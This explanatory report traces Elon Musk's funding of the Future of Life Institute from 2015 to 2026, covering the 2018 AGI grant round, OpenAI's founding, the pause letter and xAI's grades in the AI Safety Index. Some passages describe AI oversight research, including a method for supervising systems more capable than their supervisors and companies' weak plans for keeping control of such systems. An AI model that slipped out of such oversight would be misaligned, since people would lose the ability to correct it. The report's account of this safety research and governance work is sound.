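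The review's biggest weakness is that Dewey had helped to run the competition he was judging. He and his colleagues admitted that they had not examined the projects in depth and had low confidence in their ratings. They also left out most names to protect reputations, so nobody else can compare the ratings with the research. But they said that many of the grants had probably changed little, which makes their favorable ratings more believable.

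### Russell and Roff after their grants

Russell's work grew most visibly. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy announced $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, which he would direct. This was about 16 times what the institute had awarded him. Open Philanthropy's staff had followed his proposal through the competition and were glad to see it win. But Russell was already one of the best-known people in AI, so he might have obtained the center without the earlier grant. CHAI reports that in 2021 it had 16 new collaborators and interns, its largest group until then, and that Russell and two colleagues published a paper on games in which all the players share one score. His game between the person and the robot is of this type.

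Roff's biography on the website of Government Executive, a magazine for US federal officials, lists a research post at DeepMind, fellowships at Cambridge and the Brookings Institution, and then a job at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does defense research. She testified several times at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. She had expertise in the subject before 2015, so her later posts are not evidence of what the grant achieved.

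### The 2018 round

The institute focused its second round on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn unrelated skills as people do. A program that plays Go at a superhuman level cannot use that ability to search the internet, whereas an AGI could learn to do both. Krakovna said the first round had covered diverse topics and the second would be narrower. A narrow call should also make relabeling harder, though the institute did not give that as its reason.

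The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams applied for $47 million. The institute awarded a total of $2 million to ten of them. Applicants requested more than $23 for every dollar available, compared with nearly $17 in 2015. All the money came from Musk, and Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, confirmed that both rounds were part of his original $10 million pledge.

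| Lead researcher | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | How governments and companies could govern advanced AI | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | A mathematical theory of controlling a general agent | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Learning the differing preferences of different people | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Whether people can split hard reasoning into small tasks | $225,000 |
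| The Anh Han, Teesside | Incentives for safety among competing AI developers | $224,747 |
| Jose Hernandez-Orallo, Cambridge | What "general" means and how it relates to risk | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Teaching robots moral behavior through human feedback | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | How people cooperate without planning in advance | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Learning goals where several agents interact | $100,000 |
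| James Miller, Smith College | A guide to economists' models of preference for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

Evans and Ermon had also won grants in 2015, as had Paul Christiano, whose grant was for studying systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked. Evans's new project tested a later idea of Christiano's, a way for people to supervise a system that is better than they are at some task. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current system, each handling a small part. Together they are slow but more capable than the person or a single copy. Engineers then train a new system to give the same answers quickly, and the person uses copies of that system for harder questions. If the method works, the supervising team remains more capable than the system it supervises.

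The method depends on whether people can break difficult reasoning into small, mostly independent pieces. Nobody could test this with a very capable AI in 2018, so Evans planned to use humans instead. Checking a long contract clause by clause seems easy to divide among readers, but noticing that two distant clauses contradict each other is harder when no reader sees both. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* reproduces Evans's summary and those of the other winners. Miller planned to examine the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the two claims about machine goals on which Bostrom's book relies.

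### The rest of the $10 million

The two rounds account for about $7.5 million of Musk's pledge, or $8 million if the first round used its full allowance, which leaves at least $2 million unexplained. Only half of the $4 million set aside in 2015 went to the 2018 winners.

Some of the money may have gone to conferences. The institute spent $3 million in 2018, 75 percent of it on AI research. At most 12 percent, or about $360,000, went to conferences, mainly a meeting on AGI in Puerto Rico at the start of 2019. These figures combine money from all the institute's donors, who that year also included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the institute thanked Musk specifically for the grants program. Even if Musk's money had paid the full cost of a few conferences this size, they would not have used up $2 million.

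The money could also have paid for the institute's staff, outreach and other projects. The institute ran entirely on volunteers in 2014 and had a core team of six by 2018. Musk probably paid his pledge in full, and if he did, what was left most likely went to this kind of general spending, but the institute's published totals are not enough to confirm this.

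## Musk's move to OpenAI and his continuing ties with the institute, 2015 to 2020

On December 11, 2015, almost eleven months after he pledged $10 million for AI safety research, Musk became co-chair of OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory founded to build advanced AI. The institute's first grantees had barely started work. Musk kept paying for the grants and remained an adviser to the institute, but he gave OpenAI far more money and attention.

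### Why Musk wanted a laboratory

The proposal came from Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. On May 25, 2015, he wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". When Altman sent a fuller plan on June 24, Musk answered, "Agree on all."

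The institute named its first winners a week after that reply. Musk therefore backed the laboratory before the researchers his gift funded had begun their projects, so he cannot have done so out of disappointment with the grants.

Altman's argument shows a limit of grants. A professor can publish a good method for correcting a faulty AI system, but the company that builds the system decides whether to use it. A donor who distrusts the company most likely to build advanced AI first can try to influence it or compete with it. Musk had already tried influence, as a shareholder in DeepMind and on Google's short-lived safety council.

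He also thought there was little time. In February 2016 he told his OpenAI colleagues that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Many of the institute's projects were to run for three years, so if he was right, their results might have come too late. He was wrong, but the forecast helps explain his hurry. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2014 he had mostly doubted whether Google's precautions would work, but by 2016 he also feared what Google would do if it succeeded. These emails are better evidence of that fear than his testimony ten years later, because he wrote them before he fell out with OpenAI.

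In public, the founders spoke about sharing. OpenAI (2015) announced that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that the laboratory would encourage its researchers to publish. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom quoted this remark in a 2016 paper on openness, a copy of which is on the site Toph's Notes. Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil, and Musk called it "an excellent question" that the founders had debated, according to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex.

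### What Musk promised and what he paid

Before the launch, the founders considered announcing $100 million in funding. Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. At its launch, OpenAI announced $1 billion in total commitments from nine backers, including Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud computing business. It said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

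The $1 billion announced for OpenAI was 100 times Musk's pledge to the institute, but the figure was meant partly to attract recruits, and most of the money was never donated. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, or roughly $135 million altogether.

The best figure for Musk's contributions to OpenAI is about $38 million. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling in his lawsuit, lists the sum among the undisputed facts. He made quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million in office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or around five quarterly payments. In February 2016, according to the collection of trial documents at Tech Emails, Altman had asked him for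 $20 million a year for three years, a rate Musk started at but did not keep up.

| | The institute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | $10 million, from Musk alone | $1 billion, from nine backers |
| Planned payments by Musk | $2 million a year for the first round | $5 million a quarter |
| Musk's total | Probably $10 million | About $38 million |
| His position | Adviser | Co-chair and director until February 2018 |
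| Work he paid for | Outside research, with work on making AI more capable excluded | The laboratory's own AI research, including safety |

Musk's rent payments for OpenAI alone came to more than his pledge to the institute. After OpenAI gained its tax exemption, he paid through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The $37.8 million that the Musk Foundation gave to a Vanguard fund in 2016 may therefore well have been for OpenAI, though the court order does not trace the money OpenAI received back to the foundation.

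Musk later claimed that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI be open source and stay a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported the judge's view that the evidence for this was unclear, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that his donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026). The court never settled the point, because the jury found that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). A November 2015 email weakens his claim. In it, he told Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company beside a charity.

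### The case that OpenAI continued the gift

OpenAI's founders shared the worry about AI that prompted the gift and wrote it into their plans. Altman's June proposal made safety a basic requirement. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In April 2018 he sent Musk a draft charter, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine." The draft promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

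Several people involved in the institute's grants also joined OpenAI. Amodei, who had helped judge the applicants, joined in 2016 and worked on safety there. Christiano, who won one of the 2015 grants, followed in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, which had paid for part of the first grant round, had joined OpenAI's board by 2019. They evidently considered OpenAI a reasonable place to pursue the same goal.

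Promises about the distant future are easy to make, however, and nobody was close to AGI in 2018. The staff's decision to spend their careers there is stronger evidence, though researchers might join a laboratory they wished did not exist because they thought their presence would make it safer.

### The case that OpenAI reversed it

The institute had refused to fund proposals for making AI more capable, whereas OpenAI existed partly to do that work before a competitor did.

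The emails show OpenAI competing with DeepMind from the start. On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new employees "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind would beat them unless OpenAI hired the world's best researchers. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wanted to increase OpenAI's graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He budgeted $12 million for the hardware, about eight times the institute's largest award, which was $1.5 million over several years.

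Safety researchers criticized the plan for openness from the start. Alexander's essay appeared six days after the launch. His concern, as Sutskever summarized it, was that AI ability might jump suddenly at a time when unsafe systems were easier to build than safe ones. If OpenAI had published everything, an unscrupulous group with enough computers could then build an unsafe one. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk the essay and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, and that sharing was useful in the meantime for recruiting. Musk agreed, answering "Yup."

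In the passage of his paper quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), Bostrom wrote that openness about safety methods and goals is probably good, but that openness about source code and scientific results could tighten the competition, so that a developer who took time over safety measures would lose. He also acknowledged Musk's side of the argument, that closer competition makes it harder for one developer to keep all the benefits.

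A harsher post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected to the laboratory itself. It described how Musk's alarm led to the creation of OpenAI at a time when DeepMind was widely regarded as the leading AI research organization. The author thought new information might change his mind a good deal.

The institute's own leaders were more careful. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the launch statement on the institute's site without comment. In that copy, OpenAI hopes for AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", while the version on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely". OpenAI probably changed its text, since the institute had no obvious reason to add the word. The institute then republished Alexander's critique as a guest post, even though it still depended on Musk's yearly payments. The following summer Krakovna (2016), one of the institute's founders, wrote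 in *Clopen AI* that the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI. She was granting that Musk's fear had a sound basis without endorsing his answer to it.

Musk came to accept part of the criticism. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, wrote to him that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might be "making things worse" by publishing, since Google could copy its advances for free. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was "exactly right". He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would have given it more money to compete.

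Musk's emails suggest that his motive for the two ventures was largely the same, but OpenAI took the opposite approach to the gift. It is less certain that his money sped up the AI race. In 2017 OpenAI estimated that one research group at Google had about 100,000 graphics processors, more than 150 times its own supply, and Google had little need for a small nonprofit to push it to move faster. OpenAI became a much more serious competitor after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in its new for-profit arm in July 2019, when Musk had already left the board. In September 2020, the month of his last rent payment, he publicly complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But he had helped to recruit and pay the people whose work attracted Microsoft.

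### The ties that lasted

Musk continued to sign the institute's open letters while he was building OpenAI. In July 2015 he signed one calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018 he signed another that called for laws against lethal autonomous weapons and committed its signatories not to help develop them. DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed the 2018 letter, although Musk had been writing for two years about his dread of their company.

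The institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, from January 5 to 8, 2017. Over 100 researchers and other experts, including Musk, discussed how to keep AI beneficial and produced 23 principles. Eventually 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the principles, including Musk, Hassabis, Sutskever, Amodei and LeCun. One principle asks teams that develop AI to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety standards. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project, drafted about a year later, goes further, though the similar wording does not show that one led to the other.

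The Asilomar principles had no means of enforcement. Seven months after the Asilomar conference, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that it was "time to make the next step", and they began negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more money to compete with Google.

In August 2017 Tegmark published *Life 3.0*. Musk recommended it on Twitter, as he had Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three years earlier. His recommendation probably helped Tegmark more than most reviews did.

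### What an adviser could decide

Musk's seat on the institute's scientific advisory board gave him no vote on grants under the published rules and no say over the payments. For his donations to OpenAI, Musk could advise the donor-advised funds where to send his money, and no party to the lawsuit could name a case in which a fund had refused. But for the institute's program, the institute recommended the grants.

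In negotiations over OpenAI in September 2017, Musk proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected his share of the board's votes to fall to a quarter once the board had 16 members. Sutskever and Brockman wrote back that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", the outcome he feared from DeepMind. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. He resigned from the board on February 20, 2018, and agreed to continue donating and advising.

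Musk was also paying the institute in installments, so he could have put similar pressure on it. The installments gave him more potential power than his advisory seat did. Nothing in the public record suggests that he used that power, and the institute awarded another $2 million of his money the same year he left OpenAI's board. That second round focused on AGI, the subject that worried him most, but the institute's founders were worried about it too and did not need a donor to prompt them.

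The seat was probably worth more to the institute than to Musk, since his name drew attention to its letters and conferences. In January 2018 he warned OpenAI's leaders that he would not stay where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". He seems to have put up with much the same mismatch at the institute for years, as he had little formal power there despite the prominence of his name.

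## Musk's second gift, the 2023 pause letter and his own AI company, 2021 to 2026

The Musk Foundation gave the institute $4 million in 2021, six years after Musk's first pledge. That year Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth $665.8 million. After that, Musk's money was a minor part of the institute's finances. Reporters still linked his name to the institute, though, and this became a problem for it in 2023.

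### Two gifts in one year

In November 2021, during a public quarrel with politicians over inequality and a proposed wealth tax, Musk donated $5.7 billion in Tesla shares without naming the recipient. Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, used a tax filing to show that the shares had gone to his own foundation, which ended the year with $9.4 billion in assets. The foundation paid out about $160 million that year, more than 300 times its yearly average between 2002 and 2015. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis got $55 million, and the X Prize Foundation, Musk's partner in a competition to remove carbon from the air, got $54 million. The institute got $4 million, or 2.5 percent of the foundation's giving that year.

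Musk's reasons for giving again are unclear. Several of the foundation's grantees said their main contact there was Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player turned philanthropist who was active in effective altruism. An effective altruist would recommend a grant to reduce the risks of AI and biotechnology, but Alexander saw few other signs that the movement had influenced Musk's giving.

The $4 million was probably a new gift rather than a late installment of the $10 million. VICE World News listed the two separately, and contributions to the institute had already collapsed by 2020, which suggests the first pledge had run out.

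The institute's return for 2021, which ProPublica summarizes, gives total contributions of $670,530,459.

| Donor in 2021 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin | $665.8 million | 99.3 percent |
| Musk Foundation | $4 million | 0.6 percent |
| Everyone else | About $0.7 million | 0.1 percent |

The last amount is the remainder after subtracting the two gifts, and it is similar to what the institute raised from all its donors in 2020. Buterin gave about 166 times as much as Musk. Without Buterin's gift, Musk's grant would have been the institute's largest of the year. It was more than eight times the institute's total for 2020.

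The $665.8 million was a valuation at market price, and the institute could not turn all of it into dollars. Selling a very large holding tends to push the price down. The institute lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022. It still recorded expenses of $379 million in 2022, about 27 times the total Musk had given it.

Most of that $379 million evidently went to other organizations, since the institute paid only about $2 million in salaries that year and ended it with $11.6 million. Yet its leaders still describe Buterin's gift as their endowment. Most likely, an affiliated body holds the money and passes some of it back each year. For 2024, the institute told the tax authority it had received $21.1 million in contributions, but said on its website that donors had given $85,000 and the endowment had covered the rest.

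These figures also limit what Musk can have given since. The institute received $21,898 in total contributions in 2022, so he gave no more than that, and he gave no more than $85,000 in 2024. In 2023 it took in $4.9 million from sources that the summary of its return does not break down, so he could have made another large gift that year, though nothing suggests that he did. The institute raised little money in 2025 and spent $46.2 million. At that rate, the roughly $14 million that Musk gave in 2015 and 2021 combined would have lasted less than four months.

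The claim that Musk bankrolls the institute was therefore roughly true for its first seven years and has been wrong since. The institute took in about $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020, most of it probably from Musk. If 2021 is included, his share drops to about 2 percent.

### Who may give to the institute now

The Future of Life Institute publishes its rules about donors on its website and rewrote them during 2026. In June it stated that donors did not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", a co-founder who has sat on its board from the start. Buterin, its "largest donor by far", had no formal or informal role. The institute refused money from "Big Tech" and from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence.

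Tallinn has to be an exception because he is both a donor and one of five directors. By November the Future of Life Institute had stopped calling him an exception. It now says that he takes part in decisions like any other director, under the same conflict-of-interest policy, and that no other donor "past or present" influences its positions. The arrangement is the same in both versions, but the second sounds less like a concession. "Past or present" covers Musk, by far the best-known past donor.

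The rule on company donations also became more specific. In August the Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gave a short version, that it takes no donations from AI companies. By mid-November the full rule excluded donations from "Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any other AI company". SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which Musk started in 2023 and which is now part of SpaceX.

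Read literally, the rule would not cover Musk himself, because it concerns companies and he is a person with a charitable foundation. He made the 2015 pledge in his own name, and the foundation paid the $4 million, so the rule would have stopped neither gift. From December 2015 to February 2018 he was co-chair of OpenAI, which was trying to build artificial general intelligence, while he was also paying for the institute's grants. The present wording would have barred the institute from accepting OpenAI's money during that time, but not Musk's.

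The purpose of the rule, however, suggests that the institute should refuse Musk's money too. If SpaceXAI might want something in return for a gift, the man who controls the company might want the same thing. The Musk Foundation's wealth comes largely from Tesla shares, so its grants would not strictly be SpaceXAI's money, but Musk is a director of the foundation. Because the rule names him, the institute's leaders would find it very awkward to take his money now. They could remove the doubt by extending the rule to the owners and executives of AI companies and to their foundations. This would not have affected the gift from Buterin that the institute depends on, because he has no AI company on the institute's list.

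### The Swedish grant

In January 2023, *Expo*, an anti-racist organization and magazine in Stockholm, revealed that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. The headline of *Expo*'s report began "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit". *Nya Dagbladet*'s editors had promoted white supremacist and antisemitic ideas and published articles that played down the Holocaust. Before Sweden's 2022 election, one of them urged readers to support a neo-Nazi group.

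In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter of intent promising the money once the newspaper had registered a nonprofit foundation to receive it. The foundation registered in October. The newspaper had included the letter in its application to the Swedish authorities, which let *Expo* get it through a public records request. The institute never paid anything, and Tegmark says it told the foundation in November that there would be no grant. *Expo* first contacted the institute on December 15 and published on January 13.

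Tegmark told VICE World News that the institute's first checks had failed. He said the newspaper had played down its views, which were "not evident (at least not to us)" from its website, and that people made accusations of extremism so freely that he had learned to doubt them. His brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the site, and the newspaper carried his podcast. Tegmark denied that these ties had played any part and said the paper had never paid his brother, who planned to have nothing more to do with it.

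The institute's own statement, which Tegmark posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, was more combative at first. It described the affair as the rejection of a grant proposal, made "no apologies" for dealing with people across the political spectrum, and questioned the label "pro-Nazi" because the previous Swedish government had given *Nya Dagbladet* $30,000. On January 16 the institute added a paragraph condemning Nazi and pro-Nazi groups and regretting that it had not understood the newspaper sooner. The addition was a better answer than the original. A government subsidy is poor evidence of a newspaper's politics, and the description of the affair as a rejected proposal left out the letter Tegmark had signed.

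The statement also called the headline's mention of Musk "unfair and misleading". It described him as only one of many prominent supporters and said he "plays no role in our grantmaking decisions". Tegmark told VICE World News that none of Musk's money would have gone to the newspaper. Neither Musk nor Buterin answered the outlet's requests for comment.

"Musk-funded" was accurate but misleading. Musk had given the institute about $14 million, but his share of its money in 2022 was tiny and he apparently knew nothing about the grant. Tegmark's point about whose money it was is weaker, since any donation frees up other money. "Buterin-funded" would have been fairer, but few readers outside the cryptocurrency world would have recognized the name. The size of Buterin's gift was apparently not widely known either. VICE World News put it at $25 million, which was the amount the institute had set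 aside for a grant program in his name and less than 4 percent of what he gave.

The institute had also encouraged people to associate it with Musk by listing him as an external adviser on its website, next to professors from Harvard and MIT and the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda. This association, which had drawn attention to good news in 2015, now drew attention to bad news as well.

### The pause letter

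Two months later the institute published the most widely noticed letter in its history. The pause letter, dated March 22, 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. It called on governments to make them stop if they refused. The letter Musk had signed in January 2015 had not asked anyone to slow down. Musk signed the pause letter, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By the end of the following week it had more than 1,800 signatures.

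Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported on March 31 that four experts had objected to the letter, which cited their work among 12 pieces of research. Margaret Mitchell, who had led ethical AI research at Google, said the letter was based on questionable assumptions and promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She also complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued in her own paper that existing AI systems could worsen risks such as climate change and nuclear war. She said machines did not need human-level intelligence to do this.

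Critics accused the institute of worrying about an imagined apocalypse while racist and sexist bias in existing systems was already hurting people. Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He also said that citing a paper meant only that its authors supported the sentence that cited it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cited, defended it, saying it is sensible to prepare for unlikely disasters.

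Both sides can be partly right. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control, so it did not ignore present harms. But a halt to training bigger models would have done nothing about biased systems already in use, and Mitchell could fairly say that the institute had chosen its remedy with the distant danger in mind. She also had a good point about the meaning of "more powerful", because a voluntary pause would depend on the laboratories agreeing on what the term covered.

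Musk's involvement led to a second accusation, that he wanted to slow a competitor. Tegmark called this "quite hilarious," said "This is not about one company," and said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. That last claim rests on Tegmark's word, but it is plausible because the institute's leaders had been working on the subject for nine years and did not need Musk to suggest it.

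The original version of the article called the Musk Foundation the institute's "primary" donor, which Reuters corrected to "a major donor". Even that overstated the foundation's share, since it had provided less than 1% of the institute's funding in 2021. But anyone relying on press coverage and the older tax returns would have reached a similar conclusion, because the institute had raised hardly anything in 2022 and most people outside it did not know about the fortune Buterin had donated.

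Dori-Hacohen thought it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter warning about propaganda. He had bought Twitter the previous year, and civil society groups had since reported a rise in misinformation there. Twitter was also about to start charging for access to its research data, which she said had already hurt her laboratory's work on the subject. Her complaint had nothing to do with the argument for a pause, but it shows how his support harmed the institute. Reporters in 2015 had quoted researchers to show that Musk was not a crank, but the 2023 story was about researchers' objections, with his name in the headline.

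### xAI and the institute's grades

Musk founded xAI in the same year he signed the letter. Similarly, he helped start OpenAI in 2015, eleven months after his first pledge to the institute.

Musk's critics can make a good case from the timing. The letter set the limit at GPT-4, so a new company could have spent the six months catching up with OpenAI without breaking the pause. Musk would have benefited whether or not he had this in mind. But a pause would also have helped every other laboratory behind OpenAI, and most of the signatories had nothing to gain from xAI. Musk also did not expect the letter to work. He wrote on Twitter that the leading developers would not heed the warning, "but at least it was said".

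That remark suggests how he may have reconciled the two. If nobody was going to stop, he could tell himself that it was better to take part, as Altman had argued in May 2015. The weakness each time is that every new laboratory gives the others a reason to hurry. In August 2026 Musk was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thought the reason he gave made no sense.

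The institute began grading AI companies in its AI Safety Index, which it publishes about twice a year. A panel of outside experts reads the evidence and grades each company from A to F in several areas, and the institute averages the grades. The table covers the editions since the summer of 2025.

| Edition | xAI's grade | xAI's rank | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | D | 4th of 7 | C+ (Anthropic) |
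| December 2025 | D | 4th of 8 | C+ (Anthropic) |
| July 2026 | F | 7th of 9 | C+ (Anthropic) |

In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI scored 1.23 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of Meta and two Chinese companies. That month, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a safety report, in which developers usually describe how they tested a new system for dangerous abilities. Fortune (2025) covered the release and cited the institute's finding that no major company, including xAI, had a robust safety strategy.

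The December edition found much the same. It concluded that the companies' practices were "far short of emerging global standards", according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). All eight companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers had found this "kind of jarring", since many of the companies were trying to build such systems, and he blamed a lack of regulation.

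By July 2026 xAI's score had nearly halved to 0.65. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it as one of three companies with failing grades, along with DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. xAI's best marks were two Ds, for its safety framework and for sharing information. It got a D- for risk assessment and an F in each of the other three areas.

The panel had three main complaints about xAI. It found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team." It also found large gaps in the company's tests for dangerous abilities, such as a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. Finally, xAI had set thresholds for danger but had no procedure that linked crossing one to a decision about release. Without such a procedure, a company could declare that a model able to help make a biological weapon would be unacceptable, find that its new model can do this, and release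 it anyway.

The institute, one of the main campaigners against lethal autonomous weapons, also listed xAI among the companies actively seeking defense partnerships. Musk had signed its 2018 pledge not to help develop such weapons. A military contract does not necessarily break that pledge, since armies also use AI for translation and paperwork.

Two features of the index call for some caution. Two of the 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition are new, and both fall under current harms, where xAI got an F. They may explain part of the drop, but xAI also failed on existential safety and on governance, where nothing was new. The index also marks companies on how they treat the institute itself, with one indicator for answering its survey and another for endorsing the statement on superintelligence it published in October 2025. A company that wanted nothing to do with the institute would lose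 marks on both, however safe its models were, but two indicators cannot account for an F.

Stuart Russell, who had won one of the 2015 grants, sat on the seven-member panel in 2026. The panelists' individual grades, including his for xAI, are confidential. If the gift earned Musk any goodwill at the institute, it is hard to see in these results.

xAI did not answer the institute's survey for the July 2026 edition, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a report from the news agency AFP. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it either. Mistral, which came last, at least told AFP that the institute's method did not suit the open models it makes. Five other companies filled in the survey, including Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth. In early December 2026 the July edition was still the newest one on the home page of the Future of Life Institute,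 so the F remained xAI's current grade.

By then the company had become part of SpaceX, and all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Has Now Shed All 11 of Its Non-Elon Musk Founders*.

### What was left of the relationship by 2026

In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Wozniak signed, along with the political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The press did not name Musk among the prominent signatories, and reporters would hardly have overlooked him, so he almost certainly did not sign.

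The same reasoning applies to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute organized that March, although more than a million people had signed it by September, so it is harder to rule out that Musk was one of them. Its endorsers included Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. Musk had a strong reason not to join them. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe, and for criminal liability for executives whose companies build prohibited systems or cause catastrophic harm. He had signed every major AI letter the institute organized from 2015 to 2023, when none of them threatened him personally, but these two documents would have restricted a business he owned.

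The institute also stopped presenting Musk as an adviser. VICE World News had found him on the institute's list of external advisers in January 2023. In October 2025 the institute still had a biography of him on its website, under a banner inviting readers to sign the new statement. The biography called him the founder of SpaceX and "Tesla Motors", a name Tesla gave up in 2017, and mentioned neither xAI nor any role at the institute. The page was probably out of date.

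By the end of March 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page listed directors and staff but no advisers, as it did in late November. Musk therefore no longer has a listed position, but the institute did not necessarily dismiss him. It seems to have dropped the whole list of advisers, including Freeman and Alda, possibly for reasons unrelated to him. The five directors in November were the five founders of 2014, with Aguirre now president and Tegmark chair. Musk had never been one of them.

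Tegmark apparently kept trying to persuade Musk. The Wall Street Journal (2026) profiled Tegmark in January under a title that mentioned his appeals to the pope and to Musk on AI safety.

Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he lost in the spring of 2026, revealed very little about the institute. The case was about what OpenAI's founders had promised each other, so the court examined Musk's payments to OpenAI, down to the office rent, but had no reason to look into his other payments. The suit did show that he liked to give through donor-advised funds, which makes it a little more plausible that he paid the 2015 pledge through the fund the institute had set up for its grants. It did not show how much of the $10 million he paid.

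### "Dario is right"

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had helped judge the institute's applicants in 2015, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. He argued that a coordinated slowdown could give the companies one or two more years before their models became critically powerful. Altman and Musk both agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk also reposted his August 2014 tweet about AI and nuclear weapons with the words "12 years ago", according to Minval Politika's *Маск забил тревогу из-за ИИ* ("Musk sounded the alarm over AI").

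He evidently wanted people to see that he had been right all along, and his worry had been consistent. His view of what to do about it had changed more. In January 2015 he paid outside researchers to work on the problem and did not ask anyone to slow down. By supporting Amodei, he accepted that research might not be finished in time at the current pace, the same argument for a pause that he had accepted in 2023.

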